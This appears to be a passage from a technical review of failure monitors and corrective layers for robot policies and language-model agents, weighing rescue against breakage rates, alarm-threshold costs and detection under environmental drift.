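A trigger can detect every failure and still lower a robot's success rate, because that rate also depends on how the correction affects episodes that would have failed and episodes that would have succeeded.

Suppose a robot attempts the same episodes twice, once with the base policy alone and once with the corrective layer. Let b be the share that the base policy completes on its own. The rescue rate r is the share of its failures that the layer turns into successes, and the breakage rate q is the share of its successes that the layer turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

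net gain = r(1 − b) − qb

so the layer helps only if

r / q > b / (1 − b)

The right-hand side is the number of successes per failure. If a policy succeeds nine times in ten, there are nine successes the layer could break for every failure it could rescue, so r must be more than nine times q. The table uses r = 45% and q = 5%, roughly the rates in Crosby and colleagues' test of a planner that took over from the policy π0.5.

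| Base success rate | Net gain, percentage points | Highest breakage rate that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +20.0 | 45% |
| 70% | +10.0 | 19% |
| 90% | 0.0 | 5% |
| 98% | −4.0 | 0.9% |

A robot that is healthy most of the time is near the bottom of this table. The breakage rate would probably fall too, because a healthy robot sets off fewer alarms, but it would have to fall a lot.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, derive the same condition and point out that the stronger a policy is, the fewer of its successes an intervention can break before it does net harm. In their system, a vision-language model watches a robot doing kitchen tasks. When progress stalls, the model rewords the instruction or briefly moves the arm itself. In 200 scenes, the system rescued 37 of 85 failures and broke 11 of 115 successes, raising the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. At those rates,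 the system would do net harm to a policy that succeeded more than 82% of the time.

### Rescues that would have happened anyway

Many robot policies choose their actions partly at random, so a failed episode may succeed on a second try without help. Sheng and colleagues measured this with a placebo, which was another run of the base policy on the same scene.

The experiment used frozen π0.5 on four simulated tasks: hammering a block, rotating a QR code, and placing one object to the left or to the right of another. Each task had 324 scenes with three paired runs per scene, for a total of 3,888 pairs. The placebo was necessary because three unassisted runs of the same scene gave different outcomes in 39% to 60% of scenes.

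In 400 separate episodes without intervention, the stall monitor fired in all 208 failures and in 18% of the successes, ranging from 3% to 37% across tasks. The corrector in the main experiment was a small neural network trained on successful rescues.

| Task | b | r (placebo) | q (placebo) | r/q | b/(1 − b) | Net gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer a block | 54.0% | 63.5% (43.2%) | 29.1% (36.8%) | 2.18 | 1.17 | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) |
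| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 40.7% (43.3%) | 25.2% (27.9%) | 1.61 | 1.55 | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) |
| Place to the left | 38.3% | 22.5% (20.8%) | 30.4% (33.6%) | 0.74 | 0.62 | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) |
| Place to the right | 34.0% | 21.5% (21.5%) | 44.2% (41.8%) | 0.49 | 0.52 | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) |

The formula reproduces the gain on the hammering task:

0.635 × 0.460 − 0.291 × 0.540 = 0.135

The same calculation for the placebo gives 0.432 × 0.460 − 0.368 × 0.540, which is zero to three decimal places. It should be near zero because an identical policy has the same success rate on average, so chance rescues and chance breakages cancel. Accounting for the placebo therefore leaves the size of the gain unchanged, but it shows that about two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened on a plain re-run. Of the 13.5-point gain, about 9 points came from extra rescues and about 4 from breaking fewer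 successes than a re-run did.

The other three tasks showed no detectable gain, although the intervals don't rule out effects of a few points. False alarms can't fully explain this, because in the task of placing an object to the left, the monitor fired in only 3% of successes, yet the correction rescued hardly more failures than a re-run did.

The pairing also mattered. When Sheng and colleagues repeated the hammering test eleven times with identical code, the base policy's success rate varied by up to 14.5 points, more than the gain they were trying to measure. Without pairing, a before-and-after comparison could have hidden the gain or shown one that didn't exist.

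#### A timer and a retreat did about as well

Sheng and colleagues also tried a much simpler system on the hammering task. When a timer reached the task's time limit, a script moved the arm back towards where it had been 120 steps earlier, whatever the arm was doing. This raised the success rate by 15.3 points, compared with 14.9 when the stall monitor triggered the same retreat. Pausing the arm or making one fixed movement changed the success rate by less than two points, so interrupting the policy was not enough by itself.

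They report "no difference detected" between the simple system and the learned one, but do not claim the two are equivalent. Before the test, they decided to call two methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within five points of zero. They compared the systems in two rounds and in two ways, and only one of the four intervals met that standard. The retreat may also do harm elsewhere. When the task was to place an object to the left, it turned successes into failures 12.6 points more often than the placebo did, though the interval runs from 0.8 to 24.2.

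#### A filter for false alarms

A second classifier could suppress alarms in episodes that would have succeeded anyway. Each alarm it suppresses correctly avoids a breakage with probability q, and each one it suppresses wrongly gives up a rescue with probability r. If a share s of the suppressed alarms were false, the filter helps only when s × q is larger than (1 − s) × r, which means

s > r / (r + q) = 63.5 / (63.5 + 29.1) = 68.6%

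The best filter Sheng and colleagues built reached 63.3%. Even when they chose its threshold with hindsight, it added at most 0.8 points. They consider these figures rough because they judged each alarm from a single run of a random policy.

Retrying the whole episode might be a better use of effort. If a robot could recognize a failed episode at the end and reset the scene, the placebo rate implies a gain of 0.432 × 0.460, or 19.9 points, with no breakages. Sheng and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only on tasks that the robot can safely fail once.

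### Good alarms with harmful corrections

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) applied the same accounting to language-model agents. They trained a critic, a small model that predicts whether an agent is about to fail. It rated an example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

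On a question-answering test, intervention improved none of three agents that succeeded 57% to 70% of the time on their own, and one dropped from 64% to 38%. Vasudev and colleagues tried six alarm thresholds on another agent, and all six lowered its success rate, by 3 to 14 points. Even a perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that were going to fail, would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, so a short wait would have prevented much of it. Deng and colleagues' robot trigger includes such a wait, because it acts only on sustained stagnation.

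The critic did help on a test of household tasks, where one agent's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. A 50-task pilot had predicted a net gain of 4.7 points, based on a failure rate of about 89%, r = 12% and q = 56%. Such a small pilot contains very few successes, so its estimate of q is rough. Sheng and colleagues found that even 324 pairs were enough only for clear cases. With 324 pairs, the QR-code task looked like a bad candidate for correction, but with 972 it was almost exactly at break-even.

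#### When each alarm restarts the task

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms a robot can tolerate if every alarm stops the arm and restarts the task. In one of its main tests, the base policy failed in 13.7% of episodes, and each failure ran to the 220-step limit. A monitor that detected lack of movement caught 88% of the failures, on average at step 133.

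Stopping a failing episode at step 133 saves 87 steps. The cost model counts a typical successful episode as a tenth of a reset, so this saving is worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start over on a task it was about to complete. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones. Because there are also six successes for every failure, the monitor would break even if it interrupted 1.01% of successes, but it interrupted 7.25%.

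In the two main tests, even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step could have a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% before its cost exceeded that of never intervening. None of the real monitors had a lower cost than never intervening in those tests, although most scored well on standard measures of detection. One monitor reduced the cost for a weakened policy that failed in 34% of episodes. All these failures were timeouts in simulation, where a failed attempt damages nothing. Stopping early would be worth more if it prevented damage, such as a broken gripper.

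Late alarms were part of the problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 failed episodes from many saved points. Only 34 episodes had any point from which either continuing or a scripted recovery would succeed at least half the time. The last such point typically came at step 64, long before the monitor's average alarm.

#### Predicting benefit instead of failure

A correction may not help even when the risk of failure is high. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent's household tasks from the same point with different actions. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases, and giving up was best in 48%. Making the predicted probabilities more accurate did not help, because it left the cases in the same order of risk.

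Zhang and colleagues kept the predictor's inputs and model type but retrained it to predict the value of intervening instead of the chance of failure. This cut the average loss compared with the best choice from 0.513 to 0.094. In a separate test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of interventions handed over less often than one triggered by predicted failure (35% of tasks against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

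A reward gate has the same weakness, because a large drop in reward shows that the robot is doing badly but not whether a correction would help. The gate could record how much reward its earlier corrections recovered after similar drops, and stay closed if they recovered none.

The quality of the corrector alone can determine whether it helps or harms. Daneshmand and colleagues tested different recovery controllers with the same trigger on a simulated two-legged walker that was still learning. A controller that saved the robot in 97% of trials cut the number of falls almost fourfold. Controllers that saved it in 72% and 58% of trials led to about three times as many falls as using none.

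### Choosing a threshold by its cost

Lowering a threshold adds both correct and false alarms, so the choice depends on the ratio between them. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a robot monitor tested on 2,772 recorded episodes, of which 135 were failures. Loosening its threshold raised the share of failures it flagged from 80% to 96% and the false-alarm rate from 2.0% to 6.1%. It therefore flagged about 22 more failures and about 108 more successes. The looser threshold is better only if a correction is at least five times as likely to rescue one of those failures as to break one of those successes.

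A runner such as HalfCheetah has no clear success or failure, so it is easier to count costs in reward. A simple rule is

cost per step ≈ (cost of a false activation / normal average run length) + (faults per step × cost per step of delay × detection delay)

A higher threshold makes the first term smaller and the second larger.

In the earlier robot example, rewards are independent, with a mean of 5 points a step and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ = 0.1. We assume that a one-point fault occurs every 1,000 steps on average and that the correction fully makes up for it, so each step of delay loses 1 point. We also assume that a false activation loses 5 points, for example half a point a step for ten steps. The run lengths below come from the SAS table, with the time to a false alarm doubled because the gate responds only to drops. The last three columns give the points lost per 1,000 steps.

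| Threshold, in standard deviations of the EMA | Steps to a false alarm | Delay in steps | Cost, original case | Cost, faults ten times rarer | Cost, false activations ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 147 | 6.6 | 40.7 | 34.8 | 347.8 |
| 2.5 | 447 | 8.8 | 19.9 | 12.1 | 120.7 |
| 3.0 | 1,684 | 11.4 | **14.3** | 4.1 | 41.1 |
| 3.5 | 8,213 | 14.8 | 15.4 | **2.1** | **20.9** |

In the original case, the best of the four thresholds is three standard deviations. It rises to 3.5 if faults are ten times rarer. It is also 3.5 if a false activation loses 50 points on average, as it would if 2% of false activations made the robot fall and each fall lost half of an episode's 5,000 points. If the correction is so mild that a false activation loses only 1 point, the best threshold is 2.5.

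Rare faults and risky corrections move the threshold in the same way because only one ratio matters, the cost of a false activation divided by the cost of delay per step of operation. That ratio also gives a shortcut. Lucas and Saccucci list the shortest possible delay for a drop of one standard deviation, choosing the best ρ each time. It grows from 7 to 15 steps as the normal run length goes from 100 to 5,000, or about 1.5 steps for each doubling. With that growth rate, the cost is lowest when

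normal average run length ≈ cost of a false activation / (2 × faults per step × cost per step of delay)

This gives one false alarm every 2,500 steps in the original case and one every 25,000 in the other two, which would need a threshold above 3.5.

The rule is a simplified version of a formula for factories that Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, showed that the full formula can be wrong by up to about 20% for moving averages. The formula uses the detection delay for a fault present when the chart starts, but most faults come later, when the average already contains many healthy readings. Their charts also had a tighter threshold at the start, which probably made the error larger. Lucas and Saccucci found that, with a constant threshold, the delays for these two kinds of fault differed by about 10% at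 most.

Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi recommend simulation instead, and found that 10,000 simulated cycles gave accurate enough results. For a robot with correlated rewards, the designer can combine the healthy recordings used to set δ with episodes containing simulated faults, then add up the costs at each threshold.

The comparison should include having no corrective layer. In the last column of the table, the best gate loses 20.9 points per 1,000 steps. If each fault went away by itself after 15 steps, leaving the layer off would lose only 15. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimize cost, the thresholds for five of their eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on the test episodes.

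## How triggers fail when the environment changes

The calculations so far assume that a healthy robot always earns about 5 points a step and that a fault lowers this suddenly and permanently. Floors, loads and sensors also change in the field, and motors can wear out over weeks.

The table compares six changes for the same robot as before, with a fast average (ρ = 0.1) and a drop threshold of 0.69. The fixed baseline is 5, and the rolling baseline is a second EMA with a smoothing factor of 0.001. The figures exclude noise and the effect of any correction.

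| Change | Fast average | Alarm, fixed baseline | Alarm, rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault suddenly costs 1 point a step | Falls to 4 | From step 12 until repair | Steps 12 to 370 |
| Wear lowers the reward by 0.0005 more each step | Keeps falling | From about step 1,390 | Never |
| A gust costs 3 points a step for 5 steps | Dips to 3.77 and recovers | Steps 3 to 10 | Steps 3 to 10 |
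| A hill costs any controller 1.5 points a step | Falls to 3.5 | From step 6 until the hill ends | Steps 6 to about 780 |
| A new sensor multiplies every reward by 0.8 | Falls to 4 | From step 12, permanently | Steps 12 to 370 |
| A smoother floor adds 1 point a step | Rises to 6 | None, even if a fault later costs 1.5 points | None, but a later fault sets it off |

**Sudden faults.** After a sudden fault, a rolling baseline sinks until the correction switches off, even when the correction works. The fault in the earlier example lowers the reward by 2.0 points, and the full correction recovers 1.8. A plain switch holds the reward about 0.69 below the reference, so the reference sinks towards it by about 0.0007 points a step, and the reward sinks too. After about 1,900 steps, the gate has closed although the motors are still as weak, and the reward is 3.0, the same as with no correction.

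The trigger reacts too slowly to a brief disturbance like the gust, so five of its eight alarm steps come after the gust has ended. A gate with memory (κ = λ = 0.05) acts even later, applying more than 95% of its correction after the gust. Requiring a longer run of bad readings would prevent some of this late action. *RESETTLE* (2026), a recovery system for frozen robot policies, intervenes only when a measure of action disagreement exceeds its threshold at two decisions in a row.

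If a gust comes every 50 steps, the average loss is 0.3 points a step. The rolling baseline falls by that amount, so the gusts become part of what counts as normal reward. A minimum on-time longer than 50 steps would keep the gate open from one gust to the next, but this helps only if the correction is harmless between gusts.

When the task gets harder, as on a hill, a trigger with a fixed baseline lets the corrective layer act throughout the climb, even though no correction can help.

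Changing the reward scale can change when the trigger fires, even though a frozen policy behaves the same. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) cut the reward for reaching the target in a simple grid world from 10 to 1 and raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1. An agent that reaches the target in 20 moves would earn about 10 points before the change and about −1 after it.

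A rolling baseline adapts to the new reward level, but a fixed δ may be too small or too large for the new noise. If every reward doubles, the EMA's standard deviation doubles too, to 0.46. A threshold of 0.69 is now only 1.5 standard deviations, and a healthy robot's EMA is below the alarm level about 7% of the time. The system should therefore re-estimate the noise along with the baseline.

When the environment improves, as on the smoother floor, the fixed baseline is too low, just as it is for an agent that keeps learning. A rolling baseline can detect the 1.5-point fault in the table after only about 200 steps on that floor.

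The plain stagnation clock doesn't distinguish between these changes. After any lasting drop, the old best is out of reach, so the clock runs out and never resets. An improvement keeps resetting it only until the new level becomes routine. The stricter clock, which resets when the EMA returns to the baseline, is more useful. With a rolling baseline, it keeps the alarm on for roughly 1,000 steps after the one-point fault, compared with 370 for the drop test.

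### Slow decline

An average lags behind a steady trend. If the reward falls by s points every step, an EMA settles at a distance of

s × (1 − ρ) / ρ

above the current reward, because at that distance each update lowers the average by exactly s. The lag is 9s for the fast average and 999s for the rolling baseline, so the two settle 990s apart. The drop test fires only if 990s is more than 0.69, which means a decline faster than about 0.0007 points a step.

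When the reward falls by 0.0005 points a step, the gap never exceeds 0.495. Without noise, the reward can therefore fall from 5 to 0 over 10,000 steps, or ten HalfCheetah episodes, without triggering the alarm. A fixed baseline triggers it after about 1,390 steps, when the reward is still 4.3.

Noise helps a little by pushing the fast average below the alarm level about a fifth of the time. A plain switch therefore applies about a fifth of the correction on average, however far the reward has fallen. The stricter stagnation clock does better because, once the gap has settled, the fast average is above the baseline only about 1.4% of the time. The clock would usually fire within a few hundred steps. When the reward falls by 0.0001 points a step, though, the average returns to the baseline about a third of the time and keeps resetting the clock.

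Correlated rewards make the problem much worse. With φ = 0.9, three standard deviations of the EMA are 2.12 points, and the limit rises to about 0.0021 points a step. A decline at that rate takes the robot's reward from 5 to 0 in about 2,300 steps.

A slower baseline detects slower declines. With a factor of 0.0001, the slowest decline it can detect falls from 0.0007 to 0.00007 points a step. But a harmless one-point drop in reward, such as one caused by moving to a rougher floor, then keeps the alarm on for about 3,700 steps instead of 370.

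A fixed baseline, the extreme case, eventually detects every decline, but the alarm never stops after the floor becomes rougher. Freezing the rolling baseline while the gate is open has the same drawback. No setting avoids the trade-off, because a worn gearbox and a rough floor can produce exactly the same rewards.

### Updating the reference

A partial solution is to keep both baselines, using the rolling one to control the gate and a fixed limit of, say, 3.5 points to trigger an inspection. The decline of 0.0005 points a step would reach that limit after 3,000 steps, but harmless changes of less than 1.5 points would never reach it.

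Another option is to re-measure the baseline on a schedule, with the gate closed and the robot in known conditions such as a test track. If this happens every 10,000 steps, the drop test can detect any decline of more than 0.69 points between measurements, or about 0.00007 per step. The system should also keep the first measurement, because if it compares each new baseline only with the previous one, it will accept any number of small losses.

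Re-measuring the reward level takes time when rewards are correlated. With φ = 0.9, even the average of 1,000 rewards has a standard error of about 0.14. The measurement also doesn't show why the level changed, so the lower reward from a worn motor can become the new baseline.

After a confirmed change, such as a repair or a move to another site, the system can also clear the EMA and the clock, close the gate and measure a new baseline. This reset is reasonable when a person knows what changed. An automatic reset is riskier, because if the detector misclassifies a fault as a new environment, the reset would erase the evidence of the fault.

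### Frozen, updated and reset monitors compared

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* tested these choices on monitors that predict robot failures. The monitors read a frozen policy's internal signals instead of rewards, and they learn after each episode whether it succeeded. The comparison included three versions:

- The frozen monitor never changes after its initial training.
- The updated monitor refits the last layer of its network after every episode. A penalty keeps the layer close to the original, so a few odd outcomes can't change it much.
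- The reset monitor runs a test for drift and retrains on recent episodes when the test fires.

Each simulated run began with 200 normal episodes, followed by blocks of 60 episodes with one condition each. The conditions included dimmer light, recolored objects, a moved camera, slippery gripper fingers or weaker movements, and a combination of new light and new objects. The monitors received no notice of a change. The scores below cover episodes 21 to 60 after each change. Each score is the chance that a monitor rates a failing episode as riskier than a successful episode of the same task, so 50% is no better than guessing.

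| Test set | Frozen | Updated | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 70.7% | 73.6% | 65.6% |
| Ten kitchen tasks | 69.8% | 74.8% | 67.2% |
| Seven other kinds of change | 78.1% | 80.2% | 75.9% |
| Nine placement tasks | 71.9% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| The same nine tasks, different policy | 66.3% | 65.6% | 63.2% |

Updating the monitor helped on four of the five sets, by two to five points. Resetting it did worse than leaving it unchanged on all five. Late detection was part of the problem, since the drift test fired a median of 17 episodes after the change on the set used for development. But even a full reset at the moment of the change scored only 68.4% on the nine placement tasks. A reset discards everything the monitor has learned and leaves it with a few dozen episodes to learn from.

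A reset was more useful when the old monitor had become almost worthless. In 434 recorded runs on real robot arms, the task or the policy version switched without warning. After the switch, the frozen monitor scored 53.6%, a monitor fully reset at the true switch scored 61.3%, and the updated monitor scored 65.6%. The updated monitor did no better than the frozen one in the first ten runs after a switch, at 53%, but in runs 21 to 30 it scored 71% while the frozen one scored 51%.

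When the simulated runs returned to normal conditions after a drift, the updated monitor beat the frozen one by 9.4 and 2.4 points on two sets and was within 0.2 points of it on the other three. Adapting to the drift could have erased the updated monitor's record of normal conditions, but this monitor barely discounts old evidence. An episode keeps 94% of its weight after 60 more episodes, whereas a rolling reward baseline with a factor of 0.001 per step loses 63% of its old value within one 1,000-step episode.

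Updating hurts performance when nothing changes. Before the first drift, the updated monitor scored up to 3.8 points below the frozen one in simulation, and 56% against 62% on the real arms. When the light and the objects changed together, the updated monitor's false alarms rose to between 19% and 37% of successful episodes, against a target of 10%. The frozen monitor also missed the target, at 14% to 28%.

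These results favor gradual updates that stay anchored to the original reference, with full resets only for known changes that make that reference useless. They don't settle the problem of the rough floor, because the main comparison left out the only harmless change simulated, recolored walls. The updated monitor also learns from each episode's outcome, an independent signal that a reward gate lacks. A working corrective layer would make that signal less reliable, since a success might be due to the correction.

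### Finding out what changed

A second signal can help distinguish a fault from a harmless change. If the reward falls while the motors overheat, the system should keep the old baseline and apply the correction. Setting a new baseline makes more sense if the reward falls while the motors are normal and a scale shows a heavier load.

Wibowo and colleagues show why the size of a drop in reward does not reliably indicate its cause. They classify changes by the part of the interaction they affect, such as the starting state, what the agent observes, how the environment responds to actions, or the reward. They also include changes in how hardware or software carries out the policy, such as lower numerical precision.

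In one of their examples, based on published results for a trained HalfCheetah policy, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the return by 84% when it affected the observations and by 34% when it affected the actions. (Equal noise levels are not necessarily equally severe changes.)

Wibowo and colleagues trained agents with three common algorithms in the grid world, changed one component after episode 250, and let learning continue for 150 more episodes. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

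| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 episodes before the change | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| View of the grid shifted by one cell | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Obstacles start to move | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| New starting positions | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
| Lower precision when choosing actions | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| New reward scale | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |

A trigger that fired after a fall of 25 percentage points would detect the shifted view for DQN and A2C but not PPO, and the moving obstacles only for PPO. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but a threshold tested on one agent and one kind of change may not suit another.

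PPO's success rate rose after the drop in precision but stayed below that of an identical agent whose environment had not changed. Comparing PPO only with its own earlier success rate would not reveal this shortfall.

Smoothing can also hide a sudden loss. Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate impact of a change with a 50-episode moving average, which one episode can move by at most 2 points. When the starting positions changed, DQN's average fell by the maximum 2 points in the first episode, but the success rate later turned out to be 40 points lower.

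Extra signals can also mislead. In another example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent at first starts on the left 70% of the time. Later, it starts on the right 70% of the time and its camera image is mirrored, so the camera shows "left" as often as before. The agent's movements may reveal the problem, but only after it acts. Wibowo and colleagues leave the general task of identifying an unknown cause from such data to future work.

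### Changes that are too small or too close together

Theoretical work gives guarantees for detecting changes in the environment, but only under strict conditions. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) studies a controller that tries to hold a system's output at zero. The right controller cancels everything predictable and leaves only random disturbances, whose average squared size is known. If the system changes, the old controller leaves a larger output.

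Suppose each change raises the average squared output by at least Δ. Their detector averages recent squared outputs and raises an alarm when the result exceeds the normal level by Δ/2. The controller then tries random inputs for a while, estimates the new system and starts again. The number of recorded outputs in each average is

m = (512 B⁴ / Δ²) × ln(4T² / p)

where B is a bound on the size of the outputs, T is the length of the run and p is the permitted chance that the detector fails. The detection delay is at most m + 1 recording intervals. The time between changes must be at least this delay plus the time needed to estimate the new system.

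Under these and some stability conditions, the detector has a high probability of raising no false alarms, and it finds every change in time. The total loss compared with an ideal controller then grows only with the number of changes and the logarithm of the run length.

Halving Δ quadruples the window's length. With outputs between −1 and 1, Δ = 0.5, a million steps and p = 5%, the window contains about 65,600 recorded outputs. It is this long because the formula covers the worst case. A practical detector would use a far shorter window and give up the guarantee.

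If a change adds less than Δ, the average may never reach the alarm level, and the extra loss continues for as long as the change lasts. If the next change comes too soon, the window mixes data from two systems, or the controller estimates a system that no longer exists. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) treats such failures separately in its proof. The loss comes from exploration, a short delay and relearning when detection is timely, but otherwise the proof uses a crude bound that grows in proportion to the length of the run. Slow decline causes both problems because it is a series of closely spaced changes, each too small to detect.

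Bandit methods rely on similar assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume that every change in an option's average payoff is at least 3ε, for a known ε, and that changes are far enough apart to sample every option many times. *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2020) allows smaller changes if the stable periods around them are longer. In its example, the smallest permitted change shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of (log T)/T, where T is the length of the run, so halving it requires a run more than sixteen times as long.

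A guarantee against false alarms can make a detector useless. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) examines MASTER, a well-known algorithm that restarts learning when performance is worse than its theory allows in a stable environment. In the paper's simplest experiments, MASTER would need at least 10¹⁹ episodes before its test could fire, which would take more than 300 million years at a thousand episodes a second. The paper also identifies an error in the proof behind MASTER's guarantee.

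Their own method tests directly for changes in the environment. At regular intervals it runs an episode of random actions and checks whether the rewards or the resulting states have changed for any combination of state, action and time step. If they have, it restarts the learner. The proof again requires that changes be far enough apart, and also that random actions can reach every state.

Almost all the experiments broke these conditions. Some averaged 659 changes in 50,000 episodes, or one every 76 episodes, and others had continuous drift. The method still earned the highest total reward among the algorithms tested, so the conditions are stricter than good performance requires. However, Gerogiannis and colleagues tested learners in small simulated environments, where random actions are harmless and an agent can relearn after each alarm. A frozen policy can't relearn, and few operators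 would let a real robot act at random to check whether its floor had changed.
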